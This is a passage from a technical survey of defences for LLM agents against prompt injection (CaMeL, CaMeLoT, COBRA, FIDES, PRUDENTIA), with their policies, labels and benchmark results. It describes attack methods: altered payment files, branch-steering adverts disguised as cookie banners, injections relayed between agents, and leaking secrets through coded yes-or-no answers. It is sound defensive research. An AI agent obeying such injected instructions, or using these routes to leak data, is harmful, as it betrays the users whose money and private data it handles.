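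The attack fails at the last line. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a short function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. If the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the call or asks the user to approve the address.

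The same policy would also block an email to Bob's real address if that address came from those notes. A policy that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the document can be more precise. If the user has already shared the document with Bob, this policy would allow his real address and block the attacker's, because only Bob's is on the document's list of readers. It would also limit the damage if the outsider changed the document's name in the notes, because Bob could receive only documents he was already allowed to read.

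The design also has a privacy benefit. The planner never sees the user's files, so a company could use a cloud provider's large model as the planner and run the quarantined model on the user's own device. A smaller model may be good enough for the quarantined role, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program.

### The price of planning blind

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a lower completion rate of 67%. They also warn that a quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails one after another.

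Later tests found larger losses, which have two separate causes. One is that the planner has to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by running CaMeL without any policies on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, each involving a coordinating agent and several specialists, all using CaMeL. Utility fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

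Most of the failures occurred because the task needed an action that the planner had not foreseen, and this became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In other cases, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the coordinating program carried on with the wrong data. The planner also has to write the code for processing a tool's output before it has seen any, so the researchers had to add a full description of the output format to every tool.

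Policies are the other cause. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, re-ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policies halved its utility. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no injections, and CaMeL still blocked 26 of them. A real user could presumably have let some of these tasks continue by approving the blocked call.

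### Attacks that stay within the program

An agent that handles money needs the policies. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking application. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task wouldn't include, so writing the program first normally stops it. In the other 47, the program already contains a suitable call, such as a payment, and the attacker only has to change the call's arguments. With the policies off and MiMo-v2.5 as the model, these attacks succeeded in 138 of 141 runs, but every attack failed when the policies were on.

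Garby and colleagues tried to get this protection without losing so much utility. Their planner can approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance by writing an "endorse" step into the program. A computer-checked proof shows that programs without such a step always comply with the tools' policies. With enforcement always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

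In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL failed on the same case in its original evaluation, and its designers consider that case outside their threat model. A label can record that a payee's name came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine.

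CaMeL also does not stop an injection from making a summary false or adding an instruction aimed at the user. Tallam and Miller suggest having another model screen answers for suspicious links and commands. This model would be a detector, and adaptive attacks have beaten most detectors.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that he has enough trouble thinking through such rules himself. Strict rules also mean more requests for approval, which users may stop checking. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of strictness:

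| Type of action | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Reading public or openly shared data | Allow after a basic check of the data's source |
| Changing something in the user's own files | Ask for a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted |
| Sending email, paying, or anything irreversible | Apply the full policy and require multi-factor approval |

They do not test this scheme on CaMeL, and the last level would still interrupt many ordinary office tasks.

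A program's observable behaviour, such as how many times it contacts a website, can reveal private data even when every call complies with policy.

### When the text has to decide

CaMeL can handle some requests that depend on what a text says. For "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", the planner can write a condition, and the quarantined model can decide whether the email meets it. The calendar policy may still require the user's approval, because the details of the event come from a stranger.

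A request to follow whatever instructions are in a file is much harder to plan in advance. In tests by Garby and colleagues, one planner handled this by writing an interpreter for the file, with a command for each available tool. The program followed CaMeL's rules about planning first, but it gave control of the tools to whoever had written the file. With the policies off, an injection succeeded in two such runs, using calls that a normal program for the task would not have contained.

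Teams of agents can reopen the same gap by accident. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants. An injection in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinator as a stored value, without affecting either. The coordinator's program then pasted the summary into its written instructions to the messaging agent, whose planner treats such instructions as a trusted request. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

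Their solution gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents:

| Protection | Average attack success rate over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% |

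On the industrial tasks, the separate channels reduced utility by a further 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark could measure only how much utility the protection took away. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed.

### Checking the program before it runs

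CaMeL applies a policy to a tool call only when the program reaches that call. If the last of twenty steps breaks a rule, the agent has already carried out the other nineteen, which may have changed something or used many tokens. *CaMeLoT*, the system built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs.

It converts the program into a map of all the states that a run could pass through, and labels each state with the tools called so far and the arguments that could be untrusted. Policies are formulas in temporal logic, which describes what must hold over the course of a run. For example, this formula covers password changes:

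AG(call_update_password ⇒ password_trusted)

"AG" means "in every state on every possible path", so the formula requires the password to be trusted whenever the program calls the tool that changes it. A standard verification tool then searches the map for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, *CaMeLoT* describes the path to the planner, which rewrites the program. The program has not called any tools yet, so the description contains no outside data.

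Temporal logic can also express rules about the order of actions, which CaMeL's policies can't express naturally because each policy checks a single call. A company might require its security agent to get human approval before disconnecting a computer, or to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe programs for a security agent. *CaMeLoT* caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had deliberately chosen most of the rules to be ones CaMeL can't naturally express, so the test shows what the method can express, not how often real programs break such rules.

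*CaMeLoT* cannot replace the checks made during a run. It could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL security policies for AgentDojo, and the other six depend on facts such as who has access to a shared file when the program runs. On the 75 tasks where the generated program was otherwise sound, *CaMeLoT* and CaMeL agreed 59 times on whether to allow it. When *CaMeLoT* can't determine whether a value will be trustworthy, it treats the value as untrusted, so it can reject a safe program.

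### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that click and type, which seem a poor fit for it because they normally look at the screen before every action. A planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen, with branches for many possible situations. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, another check decides whether the description matches an expected state (for instance, "a cookie banner is visible"), and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

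These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications, an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks that a program could score. The protected version solved 62 of these with five attempts at each, so the researchers claim it keeps up to 57% of performance. With one attempt, it solved 31. The 57% figure therefore applies only if something can recognise which of the five attempts worked. The protection added 1.88 times the number of tokens the undefended agent used.

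Attackers can also exploit the many branches. Most of the programs include a routine for closing cookie banners, so Foerster and colleagues designed an advert that looked like one. The quarantined model identified the advert as a cookie banner and returned its location, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker adds no action and only misleads the agent about which planned action fits. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped some of these adverts but not all. Using a second model to check the first one's answers did not reliably stop them either.

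CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks because the same click could open a tab or confirm a bank transfer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) introduced COBRA, which checks the web request that a click produces. Before the agent sees the screen, the planner attaches limits to each branch of its plan, such as the sites it may contact and the values it may submit. Code outside the model blocks any request that exceeds the current branch's limits.

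Of 74 branch-steering attacks, 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against Foerster and colleagues' design. COBRA stopped all 74 and kept 97% of that design's utility when there were no attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues created both the benchmark and the defence, but COBRA also did well on four benchmarks by other teams against the kinds of attack it is designed to stop.

COBRA can set more precise limits when it has a description of the website's functions. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In one test, a user wanted to comment on an issue on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and the injection tried to add an access key to the user's project on the same site. All 14 same-site attacks of this kind succeeded without a description, and none succeeded with one. Few websites publish these descriptions, but a program that explored sites automatically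 found every necessary function for 18 of 25 web tasks.

Planning without reading still lowers the task completion rate under COBRA. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles and up to five attempts, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 51.0%. COBRA also can't assess the wording of a comment that the agent is allowed to post, and it doesn't inspect messages sent through a desktop email program.

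## Hiding data behind labelled variables: FIDES

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, uses the ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses one tool call at a time. CaMeL's planner, by contrast, must specify every action before any model reads outside data. FIDES labels every piece of data and, like the dual LLM pattern, hides some of it from the planner in variables. The planner can read a variable's contents if the task requires it, but it may then lose permission to take consequential actions.

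### Labels and how they combine

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Data derived from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and only people allowed to read both emails may read it.

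Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who would like to see the figures but isn't authorised to. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply to him freely. This example involves no attack, so the labels can also prevent ordinary mistakes.

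A set of labels with an order and a combining rule like this is known in mathematics as a lattice. The symbol ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than", and ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that covers both. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, T ⊑ U and T ⊔ U = U. For sets of readers, ⊔ is the intersection, because fewer readers means a stricter label. FIDES combines the two parts of a label separately:

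(T, {Alex, Priya}) ⊔ (U, {Alex, Marco}) = (U, {Alex})

### How one message taints the whole context

The context window also needs a label. An ordinary program can follow a value from one variable to the next, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context a model used to produce its output. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that it used everything. If ℓ(*h*ₜ) is the label of the history at turn *t* and *r*ₜ is the latest tool result, then:

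ℓ(*h*ₜ₊₁) = ℓ(*h*ₜ) ⊔ ℓ(*r*ₜ)

The model's own tool requests add nothing to this formula because they inherit the label of the history that produced them.

Suppose the mailbox agent reads ten emails, nine from colleagues and one from an outsider. The outsider's email makes the context untrusted, so the agent's next decision, to send the summary to the manager, is untrusted too. A harmless newsletter would have the same effect as an attack, because the label depends only on where the text came from. Reading more emails can't make the context trusted again. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove that in a similar system, once the label has become too restrictive for a call, no sequence of further reads can make that call permissible.

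Some researchers have tried to make this rule less strict. One method estimates which messages influenced the model's response, then generates a new response from those messages alone, so that the new response can have a less restrictive label. FIDES could use such a method, but Costa and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that precise tracking is difficult because traditional tools follow values through a computer's memory, whereas a model may rewrite untrusted text, summarise it or use it to choose a later action. Its proposed system, NeuroTaint, reconstructs these influences after a run has finished, so it helps an investigator but can't block the action. The coarse rule in FIDES can work during the run, but it blocks many harmless actions.

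### Hiding only what would raise the label

To keep the context trusted for longer, FIDES checks each tool result before the planner sees it. If the result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise the planner sees the result itself.

The check can apply to each field separately. For example, the planner might see the time an email arrived, which the mail system recorded, but see only a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of text the sender wrote. Hiding every result would be equally secure, but the planner would lose trusted information it could use.

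The planner has three ways to use a hidden value:

| What the planner does | Effect on the planner's context |
|---|---|
| Passes the variable's name to a tool | None, because the planner doesn't see the value |
| Asks a quarantined model about it | None, because the answer goes into a new variable |
| Inspects it | The context takes on the value's label |

A stored value keeps its label when the planner passes it to a tool, so the parts of a single tool call can have different labels. In the mailbox example, a quarantined model writes the summary, and the planner sends it to the manager without reading it. The manager's address and the decision to send the message are trusted, but the message body is not.

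The benefit of hiding data mostly disappears after the planner inspects one piece of untrusted text. The context is then already labelled untrusted, so a second untrusted email doesn't change the context's integrity label. The planner receives that email in full unless it has stricter limits on who may read it than the context does.

### The trusted-action and permitted-flow policies

Before each tool call, code outside the model checks the labels against a policy for that tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, name two basic policies:

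- **Trusted action:** the planner must have decided on the call in a trusted context, and every argument that needs to be trusted must be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** if the call sends data whose permitted readers are *S* to recipients *R*, then every recipient must be a permitted reader, or *R* ⊆ *S*.

Under the permitted-flow policy, an injection can still make the agent send a message, but only to people entitled to read its contents. The trusted-action policy lets users share private data on purpose. If Alex told the agent to send Marco the sales figures, it could do so as long as no untrusted text had entered its context. A tool that required both policies would block the message, even though Alex had asked for it.

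For their tests, Costa and colleagues chose a rule for each tool:

| Tools | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sending email, posting messages, creating calendar events | Either policy is enough |
| Paying, booking, deleting, changing a password | Trusted action |
| Adding people to a calendar event | Both policies |

The FIDES version of the permitted-flow policy also blocked messages containing untrusted links. Its trusted-action policy was looser than the definition above, because it checked the planner's decision but ignored the labels of the arguments. An agent could therefore decide in a trusted context to pay a bill, then take the payee's account number, without reading it, from a file that a stranger had altered. CaMeL's policies are designed to catch such substitutions. FIDES could catch them too with a stricter rule for payments, but that rule would also block payment of legitimate bills.

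Tools that read and send data in one step need extra care. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. The agent's context might contain nothing confidential before the call, so a policy that checks only the existing labels would let the ledger out. Their own system first adds the label it expects the tool's result to have, then checks the recipient.

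### A definition of data-dependent tasks

Hiding text from the planner only works if the planner can choose the right actions without it. Costa and colleagues make this condition precise. They describe a task as a request, a set of tools and a set *D* of possible starting states, such as all the different emails that a mailbox might contain. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

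⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

If no single sequence works in every state, the task is data-dependent. Some data-independent tasks still need a quarantined model to process the text:

| Request | Category | What the planner must see |
|---|---|---|
| Send my top three emails to a colleague in a chat message | Data-independent | Nothing in the emails |
| Summarise my top three emails and send the summary to a colleague | Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Nothing in the emails |
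| If my top three emails include a meeting request, create the event | Data-dependent | Whether there is a request |

In the last example, a correct sequence must create an event if the mailbox contains a meeting request and must not create one otherwise, so no sequence is correct for both kinds of mailbox. The other examples count as data-independent only if the definition treats a variable as the same argument whatever text it contains.

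### The meeting request

Suppose one of the three emails proposes a meeting on Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie. FIDES can handle the request in five steps:

1. The planner calls `read_emails(number=3)`, and FIDES stores the emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and requires a yes-or-no answer.
3. The planner inspects the answer and sees "yes".
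4. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the event details, which go into another variable.
5. The planner calls `set_event` with that variable.

The planner receives one bit of information, which is enough to choose between creating an event and stopping, while the day, time and names stay hidden from it.

Strictly speaking, that bit is untrusted, because a stranger's email determined it. FIDES deals with this by adding the type of the data to its label. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text:

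bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A policy can then allow a consequential action after an untrusted yes-or-no answer but forbid it after untrusted free text. The quarantined model can't break the format, because the program only lets it generate tokens that fit.

An attacker who writes one of the emails can still make the answer wrong, or invent a meeting and choose its details. Costa and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could instead choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. A longer list makes the agent more flexible, but an attacker can pick the most harmful item on it.

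### How much influence repeated answers give an attacker

One yes-or-no answer lets an attacker choose between two courses of action. Each further answer can double the number of possibilities, so *n* answers give the attacker at most 2ⁿ:

| Yes-or-no answers | Most courses of action an attacker can choose between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

The limit holds even if the planner chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, provided that nothing else untrusted reaches the planner and its random choices stay the same. A developer can check both outcomes of a single question for safety, but checking a million outcomes is not feasible.

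To inject a new command, the attacker would need far more answers. One character from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, so a command of 30 characters would take about 143 yes-or-no answers. The planner would also have to decode those answers as text, which normal use doesn't require. The attacker would do better to pick the most damaging of the options the planner is already choosing between. If the planner pays an invoice whenever the answer to "is it genuine?" is "yes", the attacker can steal money with a single bit.

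The labels in FIDES don't record how many answers the planner has seen. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives the same label, so a context with a hundred untrusted answers has the same label as a context with one. A developer who relies on the one-bit argument would have to limit the number of questions separately.

Costa and colleagues didn't test this part of the design. They left enforced output types out of the planner that they ran on AgentDojo, because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them. The best evidence comes from Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model can give the planner whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and items from a fixed list, but never free text. They built three agents this way:

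- A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.
- A calendar agent receives a list of the times that the other person has suggested, chosen from fixed one-hour slots.
- A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, the numbers of the suspicious files and lines, and the role of each piece of code.

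| Agent and model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The restriction barely reduced performance when a few numbers or times could express everything the planner needed. It reduced the bug-fixing agent's successes by a third, probably because developers explain much of what matters about a bug in prose.

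Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of any list, because a long one could carry a coded message. Their calendar has 63 possible slots in a week, so each suggested time carries about six bits. An ordered list of 24 times could encode the 30-character command above.

Their 0.0% result covers only injections that change the agent's task. The attack on the shopping agent, for example, used a false warning about a banned substance to try to make it leave the right product's page. A fake review could still give a good product a low score, although the median limits the effect of any single review.

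### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, introduced it to describe what taint tracking achieves in ordinary software. They distinguish two ways for a program to leak a secret:

```
public = secret + 1

if secret == 0 then public = 1 else public = 2
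```

The first line copies the secret into a public variable with a small change, which is an explicit flow. The second line lets anyone who sees the public variable tell whether the secret was zero, even though it never copies the secret. This is an implicit flow, because the information passes through the program's choice of branch. Taint trackers follow explicit flows and usually ignore implicit ones, which makes the trackers much easier to build and use.

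For the formal definition, take the sequence of steps in one run and let *g* be the function that turns the starting data into the final data if the agent performs exactly those steps. Write *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ when two sets of data look the same to an attacker, who can see only the public parts. Explicit secrecy requires that:

if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

This definition requires that if the agent's steps stay the same, changing the secrets must not change anything the attacker can see. It doesn't cover what the attacker can infer from the steps themselves. Suppose a user asks an agent to open a private test result and look up a specialist's website if the result is positive. No medical text leaves the agent, but someone who can see the visit learns the result. Fourteen yes-or-no choices like this could reveal a four-digit PIN, since they allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations and there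 are only 10,000 possible PINs.

A stronger property, noninterference, would rule out these leaks as well. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything private could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. It does not cover information leaked through clues such as the timing of actions and the size of network messages.

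The same distinction applies to untrusted data. In the meeting example, the stranger's email never reaches the planner, but it influences whether the planner creates an event. Branch steering exploits this kind of influence in CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite another problem that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. If a program leaves a variable unchanged because of an untrusted condition, the variable can keep its trusted label even though the condition determined its value.

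### Attacks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. For example, if one attack used the body of an email, they treated the body of every email as untrusted.

The table shows how many injections succeeded with GPT-4o, after Costa and colleagues removed cases they thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The basic agent has no hidden variables. The tool filter is AgentDojo's earlier defence, in which the model drops the tools it doesn't need before reading any data.

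| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33 | 11 | 48 | 60 | 152 |
| Tool filter | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| FIDES, policies off | 1 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| FIDES, policies on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With its policies off, FIDES did about as well as the much simpler tool filter. 21 attacks still succeeded because the planner could inspect an untrusted variable, read the injection and keep using all its tools. A version that couldn't inspect variables or query a quarantined model allowed no real injections, even without policies. Policies alone also stopped every attack on the basic agent, so the main reason to hide data is to preserve utility.

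The zeros depend partly on what counts as an attack. Before the corrections, AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, all in Slack. Costa and colleagues excluded cases where the benchmark counted a tool call that the policy had blocked, which seems right. They also excluded actions that their policies allow, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants. Finally, they excluded injections that only change what the agent tells the user, such as a hotel recommendation, though a user who books that hotel might well consider the attack a success.

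The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers knew exactly where the attacks would appear. The test therefore shows that the code enforces correct labels, but not how often developers would label their data correctly. Rewording an injection wouldn't help an attacker get past the policy check, which doesn't read the text. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a missing label or an action that the policies allow.

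### Utility with GPT-4o and o1

The cost depends heavily on the application, because data-dependent tasks are common in some and rare in others:

| Category | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | 47.5% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

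The next table shows utility without attacks. o1 was OpenAI's reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic, policies off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | Basic, policies on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
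| o1 | Basic, policies off | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1 | Basic, policies on | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1 | FIDES, policies on | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Costa and colleagues' main result is that FIDES completes more tasks than a basic agent that has to obey the same policies, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, averaged over the four applications. Compared with an undefended agent, average utility falls from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 84% to 61% with o1. According to the summary of the research, the loss from hiding data is only 6.3% when the policies are off, but that figure is for o1. The equivalent loss with GPT-4o was 23.7 points.

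Many of the failures in banking were intended. Several tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a planner that has read the file can no longer make payments. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the names of variables, or needlessly made its context untrusted by listing all the Slack channels when the user had already named the right one. The basic agent with policies did better than FIDES only in travel, because many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted context.

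Some successes also relied on guesses. In one task, the user asked the agent to change the banking password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to the transaction amounts, which were trusted, but not the descriptions, which were hidden. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed.

The version of FIDES that can't inspect variables or query a quarantined model shows how common guessing may be. None of the travel tasks should be possible without reading untrusted text, yet with the policies off this version completed 43% of them with GPT-4o and 2% with o1. Some of GPT-4o's successes were lucky guesses, such as choosing a highly rated hotel without seeing any ratings, so its scores probably overstate how well it can work with hidden data.

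If FIDES completed every data-independent task and no others, it would complete 77 of the 97 tasks, or 79%. With o1 and its policies on, it completed about 62%. Better models might close some of this gap, but they haven't done so automatically. When Kolluri and colleagues re-ran FIDES in 2026, it completed the following shares of tasks without asking a person to approve anything:

| Model | Utility |
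|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.1% |
| o4-mini | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% |

Costa and colleagues also estimated the running costs with GPT-4o. FIDES cost 1.6 times as much per task as a basic label-tracking agent in the workspace application, and 4.3 times as much in Slack. Most of the extra cost comes from passing variables and querying the quarantined model. They hadn't tried to make FIDES efficient, and suggest that asking the quarantined model several questions at once would reduce the cost.

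### FIDES in Microsoft's software

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger files a report containing instructions for the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment.

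In this example, the developer has turned off automatic hiding, so the model reads the malicious report and may follow its instructions. The report makes the context untrusted. The agent can still open the password file, which also makes the context private. When the agent tries to post the comment, the framework blocks the call because the tool accepts only public data. It would also block a call to change a project file, because that tool cannot run in an untrusted context. The developer can have a person review blocked calls.

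These protections depend on someone labelling each data source correctly. The May announcement says the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a forgotten label could let an injection through. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default of untrusted and public for tool results, which protects against injections. But if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the framework will still treat their contents as public and may let the agent send them out.

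Some labels are approximate. The readers of an email are usually its sender and recipients, but one of them may have shared it more widely. Microsoft and GitHub have added labels to GitHub's connector, which marks everything in public repositories as untrusted and everything in private ones as trusted, even text copied from outsiders. Costa and colleagues say a system could relabel a document as trusted if a detector finds no injection in it, but the guarantee would then depend on the detector's accuracy.

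The released version still has the main limitation of taint tracking. Once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire when the agent condenses its history. It also plans to add finer labels and enforced output types, which the meeting-request example relies on.

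## Counting human approvals: PRUDENTIA

FIDES completed far fewer of AgentDojo's tasks than an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues, whose team at Microsoft overlaps with the one that built FIDES, argue this comparison is unfair. FIDES had to work alone, so a task failed if it needed a call that the policies blocked. The undefended agent could pay bills and delete files without asking anyone, which careful developers would not allow. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, for example, GitHub Copilot Chat can read data on its own, but the user has to approve its other tool calls.

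On this view, a system with labels saves people work. It asks for approval only when an action breaks a policy, whereas an agent without labels has to ask about every consequential action.

### Two measures of autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. HITL ("human in the loop") load is the total number of times a person has to intervene across the tasks that the agent completes. TCR@*k* (TCR stands for "task completion rate") is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions per task.

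Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task *i*, and *v*(τᵢ) the number of interventions it needs. For *n* tasks:

load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), summed over completed tasks

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*

Here is an invented set of five tasks for two agents. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action, while the labelled agent needs it only for those that break a policy.

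| Task | Basic agent | Labelled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me when my next meeting is | Done, 0 approvals | Done, 0 approvals |
| Summarise the project emails for my manager and send the summary | Done, 1 approval | Done, 0 approvals |
| Send a note to three colleagues separately | Done, 3 approvals | Done, 0 approvals |
| Do the two jobs listed in a supplier's email | Done, 2 approvals | Done, 2 approvals |
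| Book the hotel with the best reviews | Done, 1 approval | Failed after 1 approval |

The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Basic agent | Labelled agent |
|---|---|---|
| TCR@0 | 1/5 = 20% | 3/5 = 60% |
| TCR@1 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
| TCR@2 | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |
| TCR@∞ (no limit) | 5/5 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Load | 0 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

Earlier evaluations in effect compared the labelled agent's 60% with the basic agent's 100%, and ignored the seven approvals the basic agent needed to reach 100%. The labelled agent completes three times as many tasks when nobody is available to approve anything, but the basic agent still does better when approvals are unlimited.

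The load can mislead on its own because it leaves out failed tasks. The user had to approve the labelled agent's hotel booking, for example, but that approval doesn't count. Kolluri and colleagues exclude failures because a user would probably stop an agent that kept asking and made no progress. An agent can therefore have a low load because it fails at the tasks that need the most approvals.

### What PRUDENTIA adds to FIDES

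FIDES's planner isn't given the policies that govern its tools, so it may reveal a hidden email unnecessarily and then be blocked when it later tries to send a message. PRUDENTIA, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, keeps the same enforcement code but gives the planner new instructions and tools.

Each tool's description now includes its policy, and the planner keeps track of whether its context is still trusted. Before revealing hidden text, the planner must call a planning tool and write down why a quarantined model can't do the job and which restricted actions it expects to take afterwards. The instructions also tell it to take as many of those actions as it can before revealing anything.

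The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of hidden text, which means vouching that it is safe to trust. If the user agrees, FIDES relabels the text as trusted, and the planner can read it without tainting its context. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each requiring an action that the agent may take only in a trusted context. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve each of the ten actions, whereas endorsing the email first lets the agent do them all without asking again.

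Endorsement is unnecessary when the agent needs to read something but won't act on it. PRUDENTIA therefore instructs the planner to ask for endorsement only if more than one restricted action will follow. Otherwise, the planner reveals the text and lets the user approve the restricted action, if there is one. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a summary of a day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Neither request requires a restricted action, so PRUDENTIA revealed the calendar entries and the email without asking the user anything.

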